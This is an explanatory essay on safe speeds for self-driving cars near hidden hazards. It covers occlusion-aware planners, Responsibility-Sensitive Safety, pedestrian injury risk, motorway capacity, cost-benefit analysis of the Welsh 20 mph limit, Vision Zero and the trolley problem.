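They also object that a requirement in EU Regulation 2022/1426 is sometimes impossible to meet. If a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, a fully automated vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. By the stopping formula, a car travelling at 40 km/h when a person appears 8 m ahead slows by only 6 km/h before it hits them. The car could meet the requirement only by approaching more slowly, but the regulation sets no approach speed.

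Some planners slow the car near hidden areas without calculating whether it could stop. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a crosswalk partly hidden by a large vehicle. The software divided the road ahead into small tiles and counted those the lidar could not observe. The simpler of two planners reduced speed as the count rose, but did not allow for a person inside the hidden area. The car slowed near the obstruction, then sped up again and narrowly missed a pedestrian standing on the crosswalk.

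Thornton's other planner estimated whether someone was crossing and chose its speed using rewards and penalties. It earned 100 points for completing the route, lost 50 for failing to yield, and lost 5 for driving faster than 6 m/s without a view of the pedestrian. This planner was too cautious: it slowed the car to about 2 m/s, and the car crept so close behind the parked vehicle that the planner could no longer find a path round it. When the pedestrian stood in plain view, both planners stopped the car at the crossing. These were single simulated runs, and Thornton called them preliminary.

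### Inevitable collisions and passive safety

Roboticists have tried to replace such trial and error with proofs. One of their basic concepts is the inevitable collision state, which *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines as a state from which a robot will collide with an obstacle within some period, whatever it does next. A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a person 8 m ahead is in such a state if it has no room to swerve. At 27 km/h it is not, because it can still stop. The speed cap is the boundary between these two cases, so a planner that stays below it never has to rely on emergency braking that comes too late.

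No car can avoid every inevitable collision state, because other people help to create them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. The car can't prevent them all from hitting it, and the only way to rule out such situations would be to leave it parked.

Passive safety is a more modest goal. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines a robot as passively safe if it can stop before it touches an obstacle. If everything that moves obeys this rule, nothing collides. Someone careless could still hit the robot, but it will be standing still by then, which limits the force of the impact.

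Therefore, if a pedestrian runs into the side of a stopped car, that does not prove the car broke the rule. But a car that passes a van at the steady speed calculated above does not meet the standard of passive safety, because it may still be moving when the person runs into its side, even though it avoids hitting them with its front. To meet the standard strictly, the car would have to stop before that contact too, which would require an even lower speed or a wider gap.

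### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to make such guarantees practical is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Mobileye summarises the model in five rules. A car should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should give way even when it has priority if that is necessary to avoid a crash, should be cautious where visibility is limited, and should avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

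For following another vehicle, the model gives a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during that time and must then brake at b_min or harder. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance at b_max, the hardest braking assumed for that car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

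The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too short, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It can't hit the front car in the meantime because of how the minimum gap is defined. The situation is then safe again, and the argument repeats. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this reasoning to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules.

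The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Designers can reduce that risk by assuming harder braking, but the rear car must then leave a larger gap or drive more slowly. Suppose both cars travel at 90 km/h, the response time is 0.5 s, a_accel is 2 m/s² and b_min is 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 30 m. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 38 m. If the front car could stop instantly, as it in effect does when it hits a wall, the rear car needs 69 m. With a gap of only 30 m, a rear car that allowed for an instant stop could travel at no more than about 55 km/h, which is 35 km/h slower than if it assumed braking of at most 8 m/s².

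*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which explains RSS, says that if self-driving cars had to allow for the hardest braking of any vehicle, they would always have to leave enough space for the vehicle ahead to brake like a race car. RSS therefore uses worst cases that are "reasonable and foreseeable", and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should decide what those are.

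Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the strong reading of the stopping-within-sight rule, under which a car must be able to stop even for a stationary vehicle hidden by the one in front. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² from 30 m/s (108 km/h) would need a gap of 45 m, before allowing for reaction time. They object that drivers commonly leave less than this and that normal motorway traffic would be impossible if everyone had to assume a hidden stationary vehicle. Under the rules they propose, a car may assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver has not, the following car may crash without being responsible. An Ohio court that applied the ACDA rule might disagree.

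#### The hidden child under RSS

The model treats hidden pedestrians similarly. A car must assume that any hidden place may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless this would be an "unreasonable situation". What counts as unreasonable depends on limits on speed, which can vary with the place and with who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that a self-driving car can assume a child hidden behind a parked car will not jump into the road.

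This assumption would prevent collisions if everyone kept to it, but small children are the least likely to do so. According to Graubohm and colleagues, German law generally lets drivers trust adults, but not children, to obey the traffic rules. A car could therefore follow RSS with such a setting, still drive too fast for a street where children play, and injure a child without being responsible as RSS defines it.

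Mobileye limited the assumption because allowing for a pedestrian who might sprint out at the limit of human ability would make cars drive too slowly. In a later document, which Graubohm and colleagues quote, the company found that a car would then have to pass parked cars at less than 1 m/s even with a gap of 5 m, and called this "too defensive". The steady-speed formula gives a similar answer. A sprinter at 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second, which is as long as the car takes to react, so there is no speed at which the car can pass and still be able to stop in time.

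But the same document sets a test that is hard to reconcile with normal driving. To avoid responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from an occlusion, the car must not accelerate once the pedestrian is visible, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that a car might have to drive at less than 10 km/h near occlusions to be sure of passing. They consider the two positions contradictory. They also note that Mobileye did not disclose the assumptions behind its test or how it assessed the residual risk.

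#### What a machine-checked proof covers

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that the RSS rules for speeding up and slowing down prevent collisions in the direction of travel. The proof was checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and it carries over to program code generated from the verified model. Checking the proof by software rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that a real driver ahead will brake no harder than the model allows.

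A safe distance calculation can depend heavily on the reaction time it assumes. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff turned the safe-distance rule in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which gives no distance in metres, into a formula that software can check. They assumed a reaction time of zero, reasoning that a self-driving car can react almost instantly. If two cars have the same speed and equally good brakes, any gap above zero then counts as safe, because both brake at the same time and at the same rate. With a reaction time of half a second, the rear car would need a gap of 12.5 m at 90 km/h. They proved that the checker accepts every safe gap and no unsafe one under their assumptions, but a manufacturer would have to add the delay before using the result.

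### Slowing down before a hill crest

A planner that always allows for the worst case may brake abruptly, because it detects the danger only when the car has almost run out of room. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, tried to remove the abruptness without giving up the safety guarantee. Their planner generates many speed profiles, keeps only those that leave the car an escape, and chooses the best of these on the assumption that nothing will appear from the hidden area. In their tests, the escape is maximum braking after a delay of 0.2 s. To check it, the software calculates every position that a hidden vehicle could reach within set limits on its speed and acceleration.

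They simulated a car approaching a hill crest at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car's sensors could detect objects 50 m ahead at first, but only 15 m ahead near the top. With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car could stop within 15 m from about 41 km/h, so it had to slow down before the crest. Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner on a clear road and on a road with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond the crest:

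| Planner | Clear road | Hidden stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | Keeps close to its target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Ignores hidden areas, with a separate safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 s, then accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again | Brakes hard and stops just in time |
| Plans for hidden areas | Slows smoothly before the crest | Stops in time |

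According to the stopping formula, a car that kept to 54 km/h and had 15 m of warning would hit the stationary vehicle at about 37 km/h. The safety filter prevented this, but it braked just as hard when the road was clear. The planner that took the crest into account from the start gave the same protection without emergency braking on an empty road, because it had data on the road's shape and could predict how far the car would see.

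The guarantee holds if the car starts in a safe state, the calculated positions include everywhere a hidden vehicle might go, and the sensors detect everything in view. But Nyberg and colleagues calculate positions only for vehicles that obey certain traffic rules. Their test had one lane, with other vehicles stationary or moving in the same direction, so it did not cover an oncoming car on the wrong side or a deer crossing the road. To allow for imperfect sensors, they suggest treating the outer part of the visible area as hidden, which would lower the car's speed further.

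Other recent work keeps the filter separate so that it can supervise any planner. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a filter that calculates where hidden moving obstacles could be and limits the car's steering and speed commands accordingly. It contrasts this with earlier methods that keep a robot within the space it has already observed. Those methods work in unexplored buildings, where the walls don't move, but they generally don't account for obstacles that may emerge from unseen space.

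### Accepting a small risk

A car can also regain speed by planning for a tolerable probability of collision instead of the worst case. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that uses many simulated runs to estimate the chance of passing a parked truck safely. The controller drives normally while that chance is above a chosen level, such as 95%, and otherwise adjusts the car's speed to bring the chance back to that level.

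They compared six controllers in the CARLA driving simulator, with pedestrians stepping out from behind the truck at random times. Each controller drove 50 trials from each of several starting positions and speeds. In the three cases they report in most detail, the new controller avoided a collision in 98% to 100% of trials and took 11 to 27 s. A controller that braked whenever it detected any risk was equally safe but took 23 to 55 s.

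These savings may look large partly because the controller that braked for any risk was crude and applied the same force however small the danger. The tolerances were also high. The trials included pedestrians, and nobody would license a car that might hit one in twenty of the people who step out in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and fifty trials are far too few to test anything close to that.

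The same experiment included a planner designed to withstand the worst case. It calculated every move a pedestrian could make at up to 1 m/s, and the simulated pedestrians never exceeded that speed, but the car still had collisions in 6% to 18% of trials. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to the planner's model of the car's own motion, which did not quite match the simulator.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, tested the effect of lower speed more directly. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recordings of real traffic and controlled when each one came into view. For every encounter, they searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. In some encounters, they found none that worked after the hazard appeared, although an earlier response would have worked, so the car needed to slow down before it detected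 the hazard.

The table shows how three versions of a simple simulated driver performed in those cases. The distances show how far each version typically drove in four seconds when the researchers removed the hidden road user.

| Hidden road user | Standard driver | Slower driver | Driver that imagines hidden hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100% collisions, 41 m | 12% collisions, 24 m | 24% collisions, 17 m |
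| Cyclist | 100% collisions, 43 m | 21% collisions, 24 m | 33% collisions, 21 m |
| Vehicle | 100% collisions, 63 m | 11% collisions, 37 m | 16% collisions, 49 m |

The 100% figure is expected, because Ma and colleagues used the same kind of driver to select the encounters. The comparison between the other two drivers is more informative. With pedestrians and cyclists, the driver that was simply slower had fewer collisions and got farther than the one that modelled hidden hazards. Reacting to particular hiding places saved time only with hidden vehicles. Each group had only 31 to 61 encounters, and other ways of modelling hidden hazards might do better.

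The choice of manoeuvre was a problem as well as the speed. In about three quarters of the 644 encounters in the full test, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hazard appeared, and in most of those it remained available after a further half-second delay. A widely used learned planner nevertheless hit the hazard in 73% of these encounters. Extra training on examples of safe manoeuvres cut this to 24%, compared with 78% after the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. The car also became more hesitant, covering 58 m in eight seconds instead of 71 m when no hazard was present.

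Whether a collision is avoidable also depends on the speed researchers treat as normal. Ma and colleagues generated the encounters again with a reference car that drove 20% slower. In about half of the pedestrian and cyclist cases that had required an earlier response, the car could now avoid the collision by responding after the person came into view.

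## What does driving that slowly cost, and who bears the cost?

Lower speeds save lives because the number of collisions and the harm in each both rise steeply with speed. The main drawback is longer trips. Each trip takes only seconds or a minute more, but official estimates for one small country value the total delay at billions of pounds. Motorways might carry more traffic with automated cars that could always stop for the vehicle ahead than with human drivers, but much of that gain would disappear if the cars also allowed for hidden objects. Passengers and other drivers bear most of the delay, while pedestrians bear much of the danger from faster cars.

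### Speed and the risk of death

An adult pedestrian in the United States has about a 10% chance of dying if a vehicle hits them at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reaches 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, calculated these figures from 202 crashes, which they weighted to match the national pattern of injuries because crash databases contain too many severe cases.

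In the street scene with the parked van, the quicker-reacting car approached at 50 km/h and hit the person at 32 km/h. An adult hit at that speed has a 1% chance of dying and an 18% chance of a serious injury, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). When the car approached at 60 km/h, it hit the person at 49 km/h. At that speed, the chance of death is nearly 10% and the chance of a serious injury is about 50%.

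Monfort and Mueller's curve leaves out children under 16, because the danger from a vehicle's front end depends on its height relative to the person. Among adults, a taller front end adds little risk at 24 km/h but much more at higher speeds. A car of median height that hits someone at 56 km/h has a 52% chance of causing a serious injury, and a pickup truck of median height has a 91% chance.

Slower traffic also has fewer collisions. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies of roads where a new speed limit or a change in enforcement had altered the mean speed. They fitted what researchers call the power model:

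Y₁ = Y₀(V₁/V₀)^α

Here V₀ and V₁ are the mean speeds before and after the change, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the numbers of deaths or accidents. Their best estimates of α are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents, so a 5% fall in mean speed cuts deaths by about 25% and injury accidents by about 18%. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* gives a slightly weaker relationship: each 1% rise in mean speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. That figure is for fatal crashes rather than deaths, and one crash can kill several people.

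These results come from human drivers on roads with mean speeds from just under 50 km/h to over 120 km/h, so they are weak evidence about slowing from 30 to 20 km/h beside a van. The power model, which uses the ratio of the two speeds, predicts that this change would cut deaths by 89%. Another model, which uses the difference in km/h, fits the data about as well but predicts a 55% cut.

Speed may matter more for self-driving cars than for older cars. Elvik and colleagues suggest that an older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while a car with better safety systems can avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. The stopping formula gives a similar result. In the street scene, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h lets only the quicker-reacting car avoid the person.

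In September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on streets with regular lighting from 30 to 20 mph (48 to 32 km/h). Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5% in Wales and 4.7% in England, and rose by 1.5% in Scotland. The number of people killed or seriously injured on those roads in Wales fell by 11%, or by 17% after adjusting for a change in how police record injuries.

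The comparison with England and Scotland makes chance or a general trend a less likely explanation, but Wales's transport agency wants at least three years of data before judging the policy. Compliance is also partial. ETSC's *Wales’ first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025) reports that 54% of vehicles travelled at or below 24 mph in winter 2024/25. Self-driving cars could comply fully, which might bring larger benefits and longer delays.

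### Traffic capacity on motorways

Pedestrians are rare on motorways, so the main question there is how much road each car needs. Le Vine and colleagues calculated the shortest time that can separate two cars if the rear one is to follow the ACDA rule:

H = τ + v/(2a_r) − v/(2a_f) + L/v

H is the time between the two cars passing the same point, τ is the rear car's reaction time, v is the speed of both cars and L is the length of a car. The rear car brakes at a_r and the front car at a_f. Dividing 3,600 by H gives the number of cars one lane can carry in an hour.

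The weak reading of the rule considers only the vehicle ahead. For this reading, Le Vine and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.4 s, a car length of 5.8 m and a front car that brakes at 8.6 m/s², about the hardest braking they considered typical on a dry road. They assumed that the rear car brakes at 5 m/s², roughly the boundary between normal and emergency braking. At 70 mph (113 km/h), these values give an H of about 1.9 s.

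The strong reading also covers hidden stationary objects. These need no distance to stop, so the term for the front car's braking becomes zero, and H rises to about 2.4 s even if the rear car now brakes at 8.6 m/s².

| Traffic at 70 mph | Hardest braking by the rear car | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, Highway Capacity Manual | not specified | 1,400 |
| Human drivers, Wiedemann simulation | not specified | 2,470 |
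| Automated, weak reading | 5 m/s² | 1,893 |
| Automated, strong reading | 8.6 m/s² | 1,501 |
| Automated, weak reading, as smooth as a high-speed train | 0.5 m/s² | 132 |

Whether a road carries less traffic with automated cars than with human drivers depends on which model of human driving is right. Under the weak reading, a road of automated cars carries 35% more traffic than the Highway Capacity Manual, a standard American reference work, predicts for human drivers. Under the strong reading, it carries 7% more. Under both readings, it carries less than the Wiedemann model, which is common in traffic simulations, predicts for human drivers. Le Vine and colleagues could not determine which model is more accurate at these speeds.

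If drivers may slow down as a road fills up, human traffic peaks at 2,400 cars per lane per hour, at 53 mph, according to the manual. Automated cars under the weak reading reach 2,595, but only at 26 mph. At flows just below 2,400, human traffic would move faster, so the rule would give passengers in automated cars slower journeys at the busiest times.

Brakes do not perform the same every time. To account for this, Le Vine and colleagues used the results of 34 emergency stops by one model of car and drew 10 million random pairs of braking rates. They then worked out how far one car must stay behind another to keep the risk of a collision below a chosen level when both brake as hard as they can.

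| Risk of a collision in each emergency stop | Weak reading, cars per lane per hour | Strong reading, cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,108 | 1,367 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,426 | 1,399 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,953 | 1,437 |
| 1 in 2 | 6,153 | 1,501 |

Raising the accepted risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 adds only 8% to capacity under the weak reading and 2% under the strong one, so a high safety standard for brakes reduces capacity only slightly. The choice between the readings matters far more, because at a risk of 1 in a million the strong reading cuts capacity by 67%.

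The high capacity figures under the weak reading also depend on passengers being ready for the hardest braking the car can manage, which limits what they can do during the trip and how the manufacturer can arrange the seats. The calculations also assume perfect sensors, no human drivers on the road and no traffic joining or leaving, so real capacity would probably be lower.

Leaving a longer gap delays a car's own passengers by almost nothing, but drivers farther back meet congestion sooner. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has good reason to choose long gaps even where shorter ones would be better for traffic as a whole. Le Vine and colleagues suggest that a government could respond by setting a legal duty of care that permits, or even requires, closer driving than the assured clear distance ahead (ACDA) rule allows.

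### Sudden braking and slow cars

A cautious car can endanger the people behind it, and the danger depends on how hard it brakes. Suppose a human driver follows a self-driving car at 50 km/h, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 21 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 6 m is enough.

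Human drivers often leave too little room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. Le Vine and colleagues' analysis of video from a California freeway suggests that about a third of the time, drivers who react in 1 s and brake at 5 m/s² are too close to avoid hitting the car ahead if it brakes at 8.6 m/s².

A car that slows gradually before it reaches a parked van therefore creates much less danger for the traffic behind it than one that drives at normal speed and brakes hard at the last moment. This is a reason to prefer planners that allow for hidden areas from the start, such as Nyberg and colleagues' planner, over separate safety filters.

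Braking for a harmless object, such as a plastic bag, creates the same danger without protecting anyone. Designers can reduce false alarms by having the car check several sensor readings before it brakes. This is partly why Le Vine and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.4 s, although 0.2 s might be possible in ideal conditions. At 50 km/h, the extra 0.2 s lengthens the stopping distance by 2.8 m, so the car could hit a child it would otherwise have stopped short of.

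The driver behind is also likely to be held liable. In most American jurisdictions, courts presume that a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead was negligent, whether that vehicle was moving, stopping or stationary. A company whose cars brake needlessly could therefore cause many rear-end collisions and be liable for few of them, although data from the car's sensors might help the other driver rebut the presumption.

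Slow driving can also hold up traffic. If ten cars were queuing behind the car that Graubohm and colleagues simulated under moderate assumptions, each would lose about 12 s. Most American states prohibit drivers from impeding traffic, but these laws typically allow drivers to slow down when safety requires it, so they would probably not stop a company from programming its cars to drive this slowly.

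On a two-way road, a slow car may also tempt other drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane. Elvik (2014) found in *Speed and road safety* that accidents are more common where vehicles' speeds vary more, but could not determine how strong the relationship is. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* accordingly advises governments to reduce differences in speed as well as speed itself.

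The Welsh limit slowed traffic as a whole, but a few cautious self-driving cars among faster human drivers would widen the range of speeds. Driving slowly on an unlit country road could therefore improve safety less than the power model predicts. The benefit would grow as more cars drove the same way, or if a lower limit slowed everyone down.

### What a minute is worth

Governments usually weigh delay against injury by cost-benefit analysis, which converts both into money. Analysts estimate the value of time from what people would pay for a shorter journey, and the value of a statistical life from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

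The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) applied this method to the 20 mph limit before it came into force. The analysts expected the average speed on the affected roads to fall from 22.2 to 19.5 mph, which would lengthen a typical trip by just under a minute. Over 30 years, they valued the delay at £6.4 billion and the improvement in road safety at £1.4 billion. Even after they added the health benefits of more walking and cycling, the total benefit was only 30 pence for each pound of cost.

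The minister responsible nevertheless declared that the benefits justified the likely costs. When the analysts left out journey time, the benefits came to £58 for every £1 of cost, so the result depended almost entirely on how they valued a great many small delays. They expected 95% of trips to take less than two minutes longer. Some researchers have found that people place little or no value on saving less than five minutes, because they can do nothing useful with the time. However, British guidance uses the same value per minute for any delay, because reviews have found the evidence for varying it too weak.

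If delays of under five minutes were worthless, a government could impose ten of them in turn and count no loss, although a traveller could lose most of an hour. But if every second has the same value, enough trivial delays can outweigh any number of deaths. Mark Drakeford, then Wales's first minister, defended the limit in terms of the delay to a single traveller, saying that a minute per journey would save ten lives a year and that "it doesn't seem an unfair bargain", as Highways Magazine reported. A petition against the limit gathered nearly half a million signatures, according to Nation.Cymru.

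According to the Welsh analysis, the limit would break even if it brought the same safety benefits but lengthened journeys on the affected roads by only 3% instead of the expected 9%. The analysis suggests this could happen if drivers slowed mainly where someone was most likely to be hurt. A speed limit is a crude way to achieve that, but a self-driving car could slow beside parked vans and drive normally on the open stretches between them.

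American negligence law has a similar test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Le Vine and colleagues cite, the court reasoned that a party must take a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Lawyers could still argue about what to include. A manufacturer would probably point to all the crashes its cars prevent, while an injured person would point to the part of the software that chose the speed.

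### Speeds that the human body can survive

Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, rejects trading lives for time. It aims for no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. WHO describes a closely related "safe system" approach, in which planners accept that people will make mistakes and design roads, vehicles and speeds so that those mistakes do not kill. They set speeds according to how much force a human body can withstand.

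A common benchmark for a safe impact speed is the speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% risk of serious injury, or 24 km/h according to Monfort and Mueller. The benchmark applies to the speed of impact, so a car may approach faster if it can brake to 24 km/h before it reaches the person. Adding a tolerable impact speed u to the formula for the speed cap gives:

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad + u²)

If a car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s², and a person is 8 m ahead, its speed cap is 27 km/h if it must stop before reaching the person and 34 km/h if it may hit them at 24 km/h. At 15 m, the caps are 41 and 46 km/h. The stopping-within-sight rule is therefore stricter than this version of Vision Zero, but only by 5 to 7 km/h.

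The benchmark is hard to reconcile with the aim of no serious injuries, since one adult in ten would still suffer one. It also comes from data that exclude children. Vision Zero has the advantage that nobody needs to put a price on a life, but it gives little guidance on when a precaution is excessive, such as requiring every car to pass every parked vehicle at walking pace.

### Who runs the risk and who saves the time

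Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. Suppose human drivers on a road network injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would injure 10 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 55, but pedestrians would be worse off, with five more injured each year.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that shifting risk from one group to another needs its own justification, even if the total risk falls. They point out that the people who bear the new risk may not have agreed to it, or even know how the cars behave. Designers could try to reduce every risk by a similar amount, or they could reduce the greatest risks first. The second approach would favour pedestrians, who are more likely to be injured in a collision than the people inside the car.

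*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists rather than making pedestrians and cyclists adapt to new dangers. It would allow cars to behave differently around vulnerable people to give them the same level of protection as other road users. A car could follow this recommendation by driving more slowly past a school than the total number of injuries alone would justify.

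The cost of delay is also unevenly spread. In the Welsh analysis, commuters and leisure travellers bear about three quarters of it and businesses bear the rest. On three bus routes in the analysis, the lower limit lengthened journeys by an estimated 5%, 8% and 12%. Some of the people delayed do not own a car and would also benefit from safer streets.

Engineers make these choices even if they never discuss them. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that the objectives and trade-offs engineers build into a car deserve more attention than the rare cases in which it must choose whom to harm. For instance, changing the rewards and penalties in Thornton's planner could make the car more patient or more dangerous.

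### Ten seconds per trip

A small example shows where the three approaches differ. Suppose a company's cars slow down near parked vehicles, delaying each trip by 10 seconds. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Trips per day | 100,000 |
| People in each car | 1 |
| Value of time | £12 an hour |
| Serious injuries avoided per year | 6 |
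| Value of avoiding a serious injury | £250,000 |

The fleet makes 36.5 million trips a year, so its passengers lose about 101,000 hours, worth £1.2 million. The injuries avoided are worth £1.5 million, so slowing down passes the cost-benefit test. If each trip also delays one other driver by 10 s, the cost doubles to £2.4 million and slowing down fails the test. Even without that extra delay, it would fail if the cars prevented four injuries instead of six.

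Under Vision Zero, the company would ask whether a person who steps out could be seriously injured at the speed the cars now drive, and would slow them further if so, regardless of either total. On the third view, the important comparison is between a passenger who loses about 3 pence worth of time and a pedestrian who might lose a leg. Most people would think it reasonable for the passenger to lose that much time, but the same comparison would justify a delay of 20 s or 30 s, so it does not show how long a delay would be too long.

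### Whether to accept the remaining risk

The best argument for accepting some risk is that people may drive themselves if self-driving cars are too slow. Suppose self-driving cars at normal speeds injure half as many people per trip as human drivers do, and more cautious ones injure 40% as many. If more than one in six passengers go back to driving themselves because the cautious cars are slower, the extra caution causes more injuries than it prevents. Eliminating all risk is also impossible, because someone can run into the side of even a stopped car.

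There is a strong argument that cars should slow down near children and other pedestrians whenever that would remove a risk to them. A child behind a van gains nothing from the seconds a passenger saves, has not agreed to the danger and may be too young to judge it. The company chooses the speed in advance, knowing that over millions of trips some child will run into the road. Parents can protect their children by keeping them indoors, but then the children lose the use of the street so that passengers can save time.

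The first argument is also weaker in these places, because few passengers would give up a service that slows for a few seconds outside a school, though many might if it took twice as long to cross a city. The evidence therefore supports a strict rule where children are likely to be close to the car's path, and a more permissive one on motorways, where pedestrians are rare and the strong reading would greatly reduce road capacity.

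Busy streets lined with parked vehicles are the hardest case, because a strict rule would slow the car for most of the trip. A city could reduce the conflict between speed and safety by removing parking spaces near crossings and schools, so that the sensors detect people sooner. Residents and visitors who park there would then share the burden.

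## Does driving slowly enough spare the car from choosing whom to hit?

A self-driving car that drives slowly enough to stop in time will seldom have to choose whom to hit, but it cannot avoid every such choice. Another driver may swerve into it, or an animal may leap out too late for the car to stop. Some philosophers argue that the car should then brake in its lane, either because swerving is more dangerous or because swerving moves the danger to someone who was safe. Slow driving protects animals too, but mainly on streets where the car already slows for people.

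### The trolley problem

In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philippa Foot introduced the thought experiment in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it. About 90% of people approve of switching the trolley, according to research reviewed in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017). In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and only about 10% approve of that. Lawlor points out in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2021) that the philosophical problem is to explain why such similar cases seem so different, rather than to decide what to do in one of them.

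*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its programmers had to decide in advance whether it should ever run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital sooner. Newspapers began comparing cars to trolleys around 2015. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2020) describes how writers had adapted the trolley problem by replacing the trolley with a car, the bystander with the car's software and the track with a road with barriers. In Jason Millar's tunnel problem, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre recounts, a child blocks the entrance to a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. The car can kill the child, or steer into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

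The story begins when it is too late to stop, and leaves out why the car approached the tunnel so fast. The novelist Dorothy Allison made a similar complaint about a puzzle in which one lifeboat can reach either five people or one. According to Nyholm, she refused to choose and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

### Johansson and Nilsson's argument

Johansson and Nilsson (2016), in *Disarming the Trolley Problem*, make the equivalent argument for self-driving cars:

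1. Designers of any safety-critical product must keep the probability of dangerous failures acceptably low. For a self-driving car, these include situations in which it would have to choose whom to harm.
2. The car must therefore estimate how well it could handle a surprise at that moment.
3. It must adjust its driving to match, for instance by slowing down or leaving a larger gap.
4. If designers limit the risk of a surprise the car can't handle as strictly as they limit other failures, the remaining risk of a dilemma is as acceptable as those other risks.

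In fog, the sensors detect a pedestrian later, so the car should slow down. Rule 5 of the German code also requires designers to prevent critical situations, but Johansson and Nilsson put that requirement in a form the car can calculate.

They claim only that dilemmas can become acceptably rare. Trent Victor, a safety engineer at Volvo, went further, saying that the car would look far enough ahead to avoid any conflict serious enough to call for an ethical choice, according to IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief*. But he also said that if such a conflict did occur, the car would slow down in a straight line, as Digital Trends reported.

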